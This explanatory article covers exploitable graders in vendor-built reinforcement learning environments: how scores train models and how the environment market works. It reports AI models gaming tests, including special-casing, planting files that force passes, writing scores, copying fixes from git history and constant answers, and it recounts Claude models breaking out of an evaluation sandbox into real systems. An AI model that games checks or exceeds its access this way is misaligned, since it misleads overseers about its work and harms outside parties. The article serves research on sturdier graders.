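# Exploitable graders in large, vendor-built reinforcement learning environment suites

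## What a training environment and its grader do

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by letting it attempt something, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. When the model writes code or operates a computer, the attempts happen inside an environment, which is a simulated setting such as a copy of a website or a code repository in a container (a sealed-off, disposable computer system). A task is one instruction to carry out in that environment, together with its grader, the program or model that scores the attempt. Developers train on thousands of these tasks. People can't score that many attempts by hand, so the grader's score is usually the only judgment of the work that affects the model.

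Terminology varies between companies. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, note that some use "environment" for a single container with one task and others for a collection of containers with many tasks. A copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one, because setting up another repository is easy. Graders are also called "verifiers" or "scorers", according to documentation from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and typically return a reward between 0 and 1. An environment suite is the whole collection of environments in a training run.

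Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes one format in which a task is a folder containing a text file with the instruction, a settings file, a recipe for building the container, and tests with a script that writes the reward.

### One task from start to finish

Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug. If a program gave Django a memoryview (a Python object that points at raw binary data) to send to a visitor, Django sent a text description of the object instead of the data. After somebody reported the bug, a contributor fixed it in a couple of lines, and the project's maintainers accepted the fix along with a new test.

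That history is enough to make a task. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and discarded any candidate where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The contributor's original fix serves as the reference solution, which is already known to be correct and can be used to check graders and attempts. Coding datasets usually call it the gold patch.

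SWE-bench is a benchmark for measuring models, but developers build training tasks in much the same way. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model from China, describes more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, all built from real issues and pull requests with tests of this kind.

A model attempting the Django task receives the bug report and the repository as it stood before the fix, without the new test. The harness, the software that runs the environment, passes the model's actions to the environment and returns the results. Some engineers use "agent harness" only for the part that lets the model act and have a separate name for the part that runs and grades tasks, but "harness" here covers both. In the software engineering environments behind *INTELLECT-3* (2025), for example, the model can run shell commands and edit files for up to 200 turns before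 it submits. In the Django case, it might search for the code that builds responses, reproduce the bug, change a function, rerun the existing tests and submit. One complete attempt, from the instruction to the score, is called a rollout.

After the model submits its patch, the harness runs the hidden tests. Some failed before the patch and should now pass. Others passed before and should still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else; the median SWE-bench task has 51 of these. The usual scoring rule, which *SWE-World* (2026) writes out formally, gives a reward of 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise, without anyone reading the patch. The training software then works out how much to encourage or discourage each scored rollout and updates the model's weights accordingly.

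Those tests can cover little of the software. The average SWE-bench codebase has 438,000 lines. Jimenez and colleagues found that 40% of tasks have two or more tests that the fix must turn from failing to passing, so the other 60% have only one. In the Django task, the new test builds a response from a memoryview containing the word "memoryview" and checks that the same word comes out.

### Passing without solving

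The real fix converts any memoryview into the bytes it points at. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write wrong patches that would pass the tests of SWE-bench tasks. For this task, it wrote a patch that passes by returning the literal bytes "memoryview". A website running that patch would send visitors the word "memoryview" instead of the image or file they had asked for.

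This is called special-casing, which means writing code that returns the answers particular tests expect without solving the general problem. It is one form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task's designer intended. A task is hackable if its grader accepts at least one wrong solution. Rajan counts a passing patch as wrong if running it and the reference solution shows that they behave differently on some input.

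Rajan's attacker had instructions to cheat and could see the tests, so the Django patch is good evidence of what the tests let through but only weak evidence of what a model would do unprompted. Rajan also looked at solutions that an openly released coding model had trained on. The model's developers had kept these solutions because they passed their tests, and the data included no instruction to attack anything. One solution skips the exact data path that the test checks. Another recognizes the test's random seeds and returns answers from a prewritten table.

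The definition of reward hacking doesn't require an intention to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, takes the same approach to cheating on evaluations. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, and treats whether the model understood that intent as a separate question. This approach also makes sense in training, because a model that special-cases out of confusion gets the same reward as one that does it knowingly.

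Automated tests have a fairly good reputation for resisting exploitation. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it did not use neural networks to grade math and code because it had seen models hack such graders in large training runs. Instead, it checked math answers by rule and ran code against predefined test cases. This prevents a model from earning reward by persuading or confusing a neural grader, but graders can still fail in other ways, for example by checking only one value when the task calls for a general solution.

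Graders also reject correct work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that in the company's own testing, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark until a researcher found several faults, including a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected correct solutions.

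Rejecting correct work and accepting wrong work are different grader errors, and a check for one can miss the other completely. If the reference solution passes the grader, then the task is solvable and the grader accepts at least one correct answer, but it may also accept wrong ones. The Django task passes this check and still accepts the patch that returns "memoryview". The two errors also affect training differently, since the first discourages good attempts and the second encourages bad ones.

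### How a score becomes a change in the model

Many training runs turn scores into weight changes using Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group. The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage:

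advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Shao and colleagues used 64 attempts per question, and DeepSeek-R1's developers used 16.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the Django task. One fixes the bug, one passes by returning the literal "memoryview", and six fail. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433.

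| Attempts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 honest pass | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 1 special-cased pass | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 failures | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Both passes get the same push, because the formula takes only the reward from the grader and both rewards are 1. Other versions of the formula change the size of the push, but none can separate the two passes. The table divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) specifies. Software that divides by seven instead gives each pass +1.62 and each failure −0.54. Dr. GRPO, a later variant described in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), skips the division by the standard deviation and gives each pass +0.75.

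*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) expresses the missing information as a second, ideal score, which is 1 only if the code meets the specification. The honest fix and the special-cased patch both get 1 from the grader, but on the ideal score the honest fix gets 1 and the patch gets 0. The training software needs the tests because it doesn't have the ideal score.

In GRPO as Shao and colleagues set it up for final-answer rewards, the advantage applies to every token (roughly, every word fragment) of the attempt. The +1.73 therefore applies to the line that returns "memoryview", to whatever led the model there, such as searching for the value a test expects, and to a closing message announcing that the bug is fixed. A careful attempt that missed only one edge case gets −0.58, like the other failures.

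The honest pass also gets full reward, so one hackable task won't necessarily teach a model to cheat. With equal advantages, honest fixing gets most of the reinforcement if it accounts for most of the model's successful attempts. On harder tasks the special case may well be easier to find, and special-casing then gets most of the reinforcement, unless someone changes the grader to score it 0.

### Tasks with no honest solution

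The extreme case is a task that nobody can solve honestly. Anthropic deliberately built some of these tasks to see what its models would do. In one example from the Claude 4 system card (2025), Anthropic asked for a function that computes integrals and supplied four tests. The fourth test expects 0.152621, but the right answer is about 0.8427, so no correct function can pass it. Without instructions about faulty tests, Claude Opus 4 wrote correct code, got stuck on the fourth test, and then added a special case for that input, mentioning in its reply that the expected value looked wrong. When also asked to report faulty tests, it left the correct code alone and reported the fault.

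That result is fairly encouraging, but it comes from an evaluation. If the same task were used in training with a grader that requires all four tests to pass, an attempt that reports the faulty test would get 0 and one that special-cases it would get 1. With seven honest attempts and one special-cased attempt, the mean reward is 0.125, so the special-cased attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest one gets −0.38. The passing attempt is reinforced more strongly than in the Django example because passes are rarer. With pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage of a pass equals the square root of the ratio of failures to passes.

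An unsolvable task is only wasteful until an attempt passes by hacking the grader. Barber and Denain explain that when every attempt in a group gets the same score, the scores give no signal about which approach works better, and that some training methods filter out tasks with no successful attempts. Once a hack passes, training on the task can only reinforce the hack, because no legitimate attempt can pass.

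Impossible tasks turn up in real training sets by accident. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which documents repairs made during a large training run, reports tasks with empty instructions in the open collection R2E-Gym and 982 tasks in another, TMax-15K, that lacked programs they needed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies environments that are vulnerable to cheating or "impossible to solve without cheating" as disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior in the company's models. It doesn't separate the two kinds, so it's hard to know how much of that behavior comes from impossible tasks.

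In its guide to evaluations, Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task itself is most likely at fault. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted to see at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before using a task. But a hack also counts as a success, so a single special-cased pass in 64 attempts makes an impossible task look hard but fair. In a GRPO group of that size, the pass would get an advantage of +7.9.

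## Who builds the environments and what a buyer can check

Since 2025, AI companies have bought many environments from outside firms, so the developer that trains on a hackable task often didn't write the task's grader. The vendor may write the grader while the developer holds the record of what models do to pass it.

Barber and Denain found several kinds of builder through calls and messages with 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. The newest builders are start-ups that specialize in environments. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put their number at more than 35 in January 2026. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some hire overseas programmers to copy sites such as DoorDash so that a model can practice ordering food. Others, such as Mechanize, build software engineering tasks.

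Older data companies, including Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, used to sell mainly human-labeled data and now sell environments too. Their main asset is a large pool of contractors, so they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire. Product companies are also well placed to build environments, since Slack, for example, knows Slack's edge cases better than anyone. Barber and Denain point to partnerships such as Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, but don't know exactly what the partners contribute. Developers also build environments themselves, which saves them the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities confidential. One founder had recently seen "substantially more" of this in-house work.

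The big American developers seem to buy environments in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer, and requires most of them to use particular sandbox frameworks. They think OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams drive the purchases. These are outside analysts' beliefs, not company disclosures. If they are right, the kind of scrutiny a vendor's work gets depends on who buys it.

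### What a task costs to buy and to use

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. An exclusive environment costs about four to five times as much as one the vendor can also sell to others.

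A developer that buys a task must also pay to run a model on it hundreds of times. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers face a choice between a few carefully engineered tasks and many cheap ones that teach less. Their company, Mechanize, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, assuming the task is used five times, with 64 attempts each time at $7.50 per attempt (500,000 tokens at $15 per million). That is 12 times the price of a $200 task and 1.2 times the price of a $2,000 one.

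Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits from an estimate that makes expensive tasks look sensible. A passage from an AI Alignment Forum post, quoted by the commenter jsd, gives a guess of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software engineering task, based on an assumed 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each.

A published training run offers a rough check on the two guesses. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger of two models at $2.6 million. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted at least 30 steps. The cost was therefore no more than about $55 each time a task came up, or $3.45 per attempt, which falls between the two guesses. At that rate, Mechanize's 320 attempts per task would cost about $1,100.

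The $2,400 figure may be too high for some developers, but the compute used on a task can still easily cost as much as the task itself, or more. If the grader is hackable, some of that compute trains the model to hack. So it makes little sense for a buyer to save $500 on a task by accepting a worse grader, at least if the buyer can tell which grader is worse.

### How many tasks a run uses

The most detailed task counts come from Chinese developers' technical reports. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) both break down the tasks that train models to use tools.

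| Kind of task | DeepSeek, December 2025 | Xiaomi, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 24,667 | 120,000 |
| Web search | 50,275 | 150,000 |
| General tool use | 4,417 | 50,000 |
| Problems solved by running code in a notebook | 5,908 | not listed |
| Total | 85,267 | 320,000 |

The number of environments can be much smaller than the number of tasks. DeepSeek's 4,417 general tasks, for example, came from 1,827 environments.

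DeepSeek took coding tasks from GitHub and had AI agents write many of the rest of its 85,267 tasks. Buying that many at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost $17 million to $171 million. By the time of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), agents were also building coding tasks from the work sessions of employees and outside partners, and training needed millions of sandboxes at once. DeepSeek attributes essentially all of that model's gains from this stage of training to better data and environments, not to new algorithms.

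These numbers suggest purchased tasks are a minority in runs of this kind, but it's hard to be sure. Xiaomi lists "licensed data vendors" as one source of the coding tasks for *MiMo-V2.6*, alongside public collections and several in-house methods, but doesn't give the vendors' share. American developers may well buy a larger fraction of their tasks. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

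Large suites contain too many tasks for people to read, no matter who builds them. At half an hour per task, DeepSeek's 85,267 tasks would take one person about 21 years of full-time work. *POSEIDON* (2026) describes a system that turns scientific code repositories into training environments. The system produced 97,659 environments automatically, and three PhD researchers reviewed a random sample of 600 tasks. A sample that size gives a decent estimate of how common faults are, but it can't identify which of the roughly 97,000 unreviewed environments are faulty.

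Automatic filters help with some problems. *Rufus-Air* (2026) started with 10,000 public tasks and kept about 2,000, discarding those that models never solved or already solved reliably. But a task that models sometimes pass by cheating would survive both filters.

One founder of a company that sells environments told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling up is the "number one bottleneck", and that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality criterion. A founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking, which is expensive when the product is a $200 task.

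### What the vendor sees and what the buyer sees

A vendor knows how it made a task, including who wrote it and what that person regarded as a good answer, but it may know very little about what happens to the task after delivery. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard" to say how much customers use environments for reinforcement learning and how much they use them to generate example solutions. The remark suggests that a vendor in this position probably doesn't see the rollouts from its customers' training runs.

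Without those rollouts, a vendor can miss hacks that appear only during training. It can test its tasks with public models, but the customer is training a newer model that keeps changing. *MiMo-V2.6* describes auditing rollouts throughout training in case the model found shortcuts that earlier screening had missed. A developer that builds its own tasks can send rollouts straight to the people who maintain them. DeepSeek, for instance, re-audits tasks using the attempts from each new run. An outside vendor gets these rollouts only if the customer shares them.

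The buyer has the rollouts but may not know the subject well enough to judge them. Kourabi and Patel describe developers hiring finance professionals, doctors and lawyers through contractor firms to design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score them. If one of these tasks is to complete a tax return, a machine learning engineer can see that an attempt scored 1, but it may take an accountant to tell whether the return is right. Code is easier for the buyer to judge because AI developers employ many programmers and can run the code.

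Sometimes neither company knows much about how a task was made, because a contractor did the work. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how anyone could make sure that contractors weren't "just using LLMs". Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) (roughly, "the hidden world of large-model data") describes a 5 million yuan order in China's training data market that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5% of the items were done carefully, and the rest were padding. The article covers training data in general, and the same trick may be rarer with environments because they have to run, but buyers still have good reason not to judge a delivery by its first batch.

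Some buyers now test whether the data helps. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) ("The ferocious AI data companies") reports that Chinese developers run ablations, comparing models trained with and without a batch of data, and blacklist vendors whose data is a mess. Ablation seems like a sensible way to decide whether to buy from a vendor again, but it's a weak test for hackable graders. If 95 tasks in a batch teach a useful skill and five teach special-casing, the model's benchmark scores could easily go up anyway. Special-casing could even cause part of the increase if the benchmark's own tests have similar gaps.

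Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, wrote about environments from the buyer's side in a 2026 guest post for the newsletter Latent Space. Auriel W's main complaint is that people pitch broken software as environments. The software throws random errors, goes down under light load, or fails to reset properly between attempts. In one example, a simulated sales system returns customer records that are several minutes out of date. The model makes a reasonable decision from these records, loses reward for it, and learns to avoid the correct workflow. Another example is a coding grader that accepts hardcoded answers. Auriel W's rule of thumb is that if more than 5% of attempts fail because of the environment, the team should fix the harness before blaming the model.

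This is one practitioner's opinion, without data on how many vendors have these problems. The 5% rule also works much better for crashes, which leave countable error messages, than for graders that accept hardcoded answers. When a grader accepts a hardcoded answer, the harness records a normal attempt with a high score, and only someone who reads the attempt will see the fault. Latent Space's introduction to the post lists not reading attempts and not having domain experts among big developers' frustrations with vendors. If that is common, vendors often also lack the subject knowledge that is supposed to be their advantage.

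Vendors probably have a stronger incentive to fix crashes than to fix hackable graders, because a customer notices a crash within days but may discover a learned hack months later and never connect it to one vendor's task. This is an inference from how the market works, and nobody in these sources describes a vendor reasoning that way. Vendors also face pressure to fix graders, since customers say they care about reward hacking more than anything else, and a start-up with two customers depends on keeping both.

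### When several developers buy the same environment

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, reported in November 2026 that at least nine American data companies sell to Chinese AI developers. Its reporters obtained data showing Mercor selling software engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* ("The same suppliers work for OpenAI and China") puts the six largest Chinese developers' spending on American data-labeling companies at about $500 million a year. Environments account for only part of that spending, so the figure is a poor measure of the environment trade. The trade seems to be growing. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office next year, partly to win more Chinese customers.

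Some of these customers reportedly buy exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they take an American purchase as a sign of quality. ChinaTalk argues that vendors have good reason to make these sales, because a second sale costs almost nothing and an environment loses value as models improve, so it pays to sell to many customers quickly. Given the premium that Barber and Denain report, a vendor would need four or five ordinary sales to earn as much as from one exclusive deal.

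If the grader in such a product is hackable, every customer gets the same flaw, since copies of a program have the same bugs. This is a fairly safe inference, but none of these sources traces a particular hackable task to several buyers. Anyone who downloads an unrepaired copy of TMax-15K, an open collection, likewise gets the broken tasks that *Avalon-M1* reports in it.

Fixes to an environment may spread less easily than its flaws. If a developer finds a hack and fixes its own copy, other customers benefit only if the developer tells the vendor and the vendor updates everyone. The developer might prefer to say nothing, since a detailed bug report reveals something about its training. Later customers may also check less carefully because a respected company has already bought the product. But according to ChinaTalk, vendors carry lessons from one client to the next, so a similar environment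 built later for another client may have fewer mistakes.

How much this matters depends on how many environments have more than one buyer. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that most of the start-ups sold under exclusive contracts, which would limit a flaw to one developer. Off-the-shelf products from the large data companies are probably the larger risk. But a flaw in an exclusive environment can still affect more than one model, because developers keep the website copies they buy and reuse them for later models.

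Relying on the same vendor also exposes developers to problems unrelated to graders. In March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because the breach might have exposed how AI developers build their products.

### A fault that neither company noticed

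Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of a fault that went unnoticed between two companies, although the fault was in the network setup of an evaluation rather than in a training grader. Claude models had to break into simulated computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner whose evaluation environment was involved in all three incidents. The models ended up breaking into the real systems of three organizations.

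The earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but neither company knew about the open connection until late July. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six that belonged to the three incidents. It began the search on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

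The evidence had been in the transcripts for months, but Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of them, after the fact. It now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the network configuration before every evaluation and to confirm that each challenge is solvable. Environments built in-house need checks like these too. That same spring, Anthropic froze changes to its own training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could vet them.

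## How graders come to reward wrong solutions

A grader usually rewards a wrong solution because its designer made a false assumption about the model. The tests for the Django task rest on the assumption that any code with the right output has fixed the bug. Other graders work only if the model cannot find the answer or edit the file that holds the score. The known flaws fall into six classes.

| Flaw | What the designer assumed | What the model could do | What reached the grader |
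|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tests | Code that passes does the whole job | Handle only the tested cases | Correct outputs on those cases |
| Leaked answers | The answer is out of reach | Find it in feedback, files or version history | A correct solution that the model copied |
| Misplaced trust | The model can't affect the grading files and programs | Change them | A fabricated pass |
| Constant-answer scores | A high score takes skill | Give the same answer every time | Mostly matching answers |
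| Broken tasks | Instruction, tests and expected answers agree | Match a faulty test or answer key | The faulty answer it expected |
| Persuadable language-model graders | The grader judges substance | Write what sounds complete or good | Confident, well-presented text |

Exploits can also be sorted by what the model does. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 kinds for coding alone. Such a list helps a reviewer recognize a hack in a transcript, but many of the 54 share a cause, and the causes are what a designer can remove.

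*Avalon-M1* provides an unusually broad count of such flaws. General Reasoning, the company behind the model, trained it on 147 environments and merged fixes into 114 of them. It counts an environment under a flaw if at least one fix addressed that flaw, so the counts show how widespread a flaw was across environments, but not how many tasks had it or how often the model exploited it. Many of the flaws first turned up in rollouts rather than in code review, so they aren't just theoretical.

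### Tests that check too little

Software maintainers read a proposed fix as well as running its tests, so the tests don't have to catch every mistake. When the same tests become a grader, nobody reads the code, so a solution that passes them is rewarded even if it gets untested behavior wrong.

Some of the resulting patches are blatant. Rajan's attacker wrote one for Astropy, an astronomy library, that checks which functions are calling it and applies the fix only while the two relevant tests are running. Another attack targeted SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark that engineers had already spent 404 hours repairing. The task was to add a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but the patch rejects only the two arguments used in the tests. In one sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan found wrong patches that passed for between a fifth and more than half of the tasks, depending on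 the attacking model.

Tests that check too little also reward ordinary mistakes. Rajan found examples among solutions that developers kept as training data because they passed. One, from the open collection R2E-Gym, sends a website's cookie to every subdomain even when a setting is supposed to prevent it. Another, from SWE-smith, which makes tasks by inserting bugs into working repositories, removes a login system's check for a secure connection. Either could easily be an honest error, but a model trained on it still learns to treat it as correct.

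In the worst cases, the tests have nothing to do with the request. Real pull requests often bundle several changes, and the tests may cover only some of them. In two of the tasks behind Open-SWE-Traces, NVIDIA's collection of rollouts, Rajan found that the tests check only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that ignores the reported issue gets full reward.

The problem extends beyond code. Auriel W describes a customer support environment that rewards the model when a ticket changes from open to resolved. The model learns to click "resolve" whether or not it has helped the customer. In a scientific task that Rajan examined, the grader checks only the number of rows in each results table and the minimum value. Replacing the locations of the optimum with "not a number" still earns full reward.

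More tests don't help much if they all resemble what the model has already seen. One *Avalon-M1* environment asks for a C compiler and lets the model see the test programs. The designers expected that an agent might just store each program's output, so they also graded on altered copies with different variable names and spacing. One agent ran an existing compiler on the visible programs and stored the outputs in a table that ignored variable names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289.

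### Answers within the model's reach

The most common flaw in *Avalon-M1*'s count was a leaked reference answer, which 60 of the 147 environments returned to the model in some form. Most of these leaks came from features that would be good engineering elsewhere, such as explaining why a submission had failed, returning a tool's full output with its metadata, or showing error messages so that the model could try again. After each failed submission, SWE-rebench V2, an open collection of coding tasks, listed every hidden test by name and whether it had passed. A test's name often describes what it checks, so the model can use such a list to learn which cases to handle and whether its last guess worked.

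In several environments, the model could also open the folder that held the hidden tests. In coding tasks, the version history can expose the solution. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, can keep newer versions as well as old ones, so a repository set back to the day before a bug fix may still contain the fix.

*Avalon-M1* documents this in several open collections:

- SWE-Gym and OpenSWE copied each repository's full history, including the later commit that fixed the bug.
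- SWE-smith inserted each bug as an unsaved change, so a model could compare the files with the last saved version to see the bug, and restore that version to remove it.
- In 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, about a fifth, the finished implementation was still on the repository's main branch.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how the coding company Poolside found the same flaw after a training run's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose suspiciously fast. The score jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard, but other benchmarks showed no such jump. The model had been searching the stored history for the commit that solved each task. Adams and colleagues then found similar leaks in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, SWE-bench Multilingual.

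A copied fix is correct code, so even a perfect set of tests would accept it. The problem is that the model found the fix instead of working it out. Rewarding this in training teaches the model to look for existing answers, which doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

A model can also look up the answer to a problem it is able to solve itself. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A model reviewed 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that Opus had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful ones. Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of attempts and in the stored git history in 9%. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

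This drop is smaller than one might expect from the 63%. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original score, but closing off the sources lowered the score by only 14. If the whole drop came from tasks with retrieved fixes, the model could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking anything up. The estimate is rough because it relies on a model's judgment of each transcript and compares separate runs, but it suggests that a model will often retrieve an existing fix even when it could solve the task itself.

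It isn't always clear when looking something up is cheating. Adams and colleagues describe a graphics task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, where the model found a small published program that had inspired the task but wasn't a direct solution. They decline to call this cheating outright, since relating a problem to similar solved ones is a normal engineering skill. A grader that receives only the finished code can't distinguish acceptable research from cheating.

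Environments for forecasting or trading have to hide everything dated after the model's first decision. Their designers can restrict files and websites, but the outcome may still leak through what the model remembers from its original training. In a cricket-betting environment, *Avalon-M1* reports that bets won 61.8% of the time, against 57.5% for a well-calibrated market. General Reasoning considers this consistent with hindsight.

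### Graders that trust what the model can change

Many harnesses run the tests in the same container where the model has been working, which is convenient because the code and its dependencies are already installed. But the grader may then read files the model has edited and run programs the model has replaced. In *Avalon-M1*'s setup, the agents could rewrite almost any file in the sandbox.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor, BenchJack, and used it on ten benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is their clearest example. Its harness restores the official test files before running them, but leaves in place other files the patch added. The testing software automatically loads one kind of configuration file, which can change every test result to a pass. A nine-line file of this kind passed almost every task without fixing anything.

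BenchJack found other versions of the same mistake. In FrontierSWE, the model can write to the folder where the harness later reads the score, so it can plant a winning score there. If the grading script then stops early, the harness accepts the planted score as the real one. Part of AgentBench's grader runs text from the model's answer as code, which lets the model change the grader.

These exploits come from an auditor that was trying to break benchmarks, so they don't show how often a model in training would find them. But *Avalon-M1* reports similar weaknesses in training environments. One test runner read its reward from a file that the model could create. A proof checker checked that the definitions in a problem kept the same types but didn't check their contents, so the model could redefine the terms and prove something different from what the task asked.

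A related mistake is not checking that a program was built the way the task required. Some *Avalon-M1* environments require a complete system written from scratch in a particular language, then test the program by running it. One agent was supposed to write a Redis server, a kind of database, in Rust, but its program just started a server written in Python. The tests sent commands and compared the replies, and the Python server's replies were just as good.

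The designers had tried to prevent this by running submissions in a restricted sandbox. But the sandboxing tool had never worked under the account the grader used, and the grader silently ran the program without restrictions instead. In all, 15 environments needed fixes for submissions that passed the work to an existing program or library. Another such submission was a C compiler whose output called the standard compiler.

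### Scores that a constant answer can earn

A grader can run as intended, on hidden cases that the model can't alter, and still reward solutions that take no skill. This happens when most of the cases have the same expected answer.

In one *Avalon-M1* environment, the task is to write a graphics driver. Among other things, the driver has to compile shaders, which are small programs that draw images, and reject invalid ones. The correct result is a failure in 93% of the visible compilation cases, so a driver that rejects every shader passes those cases. Rejecting every shader accounted for about 80% of each of the top three scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. That portion alone was higher than the best honest driver's total score of 0.37.

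The same thing happened in an environment that asks for an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. A program that printed "error" for every input scored three quarters as much as the best honest attempt, and 53 of the 225 sessions ended with exactly the same score as that program. General Reasoning fixed flaws of this kind in 16 environments.

It's possible to guard against constant answers and still reward guessing. A cryptography environment asks the model's program to accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones. In each group of inputs, the grader multiplied the two success rates:

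score = (share of valid inputs accepted) × (share of invalid inputs rejected)

A program that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, but one that flips a coin scores about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a quarter of the available credit. In a simulation, coin flipping scored about 12,200 across the whole environment, roughly eight times as much as a partial but genuine implementation.

Partial credit can create a similar problem. In one chemistry environment, the model had to propose the ingredients for making a given molecule, and the grader measured how closely they resembled the true ones. Since a molecule has a lot in common with its ingredients, submitting the molecule itself scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

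The gap is small, but GRPO can turn it into a strong training signal. Suppose seven honest wrong attempts score 0.5 each and one attempt repeats the molecule for 0.67. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the repeated molecule gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single pass among seven failures. On a hard problem where no attempt finds the right ingredients, training would push the model to repeat the molecule instead of trying to solve the problem.

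Graders can also reward wrong solutions by matching text too loosely. Wang, Li and colleagues found that many tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, accept any response that contains the expected answer. A single response listing hundreds of numbers along with "yes" and "no" passes every such task whose answer is one of the listed items.

### Tasks that are broken

If the answer key is wrong, even a grader that works perfectly will reward wrong answers. *Avalon-M1* reports fixes for misgrading or broken tasks in 34 environments. The faults include wrong reference answers, grader inputs in the wrong order, mismatched units, and tasks that no solution could pass.

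Public benchmarks also contain many broken tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249. OpenAI sorts the faults into four categories. Some tests cover too little of the request, which is the thin-test problem again, and others require details that are not in the instructions. Some instructions omit requirements that the tests enforce, and others point the model toward the wrong behavior.

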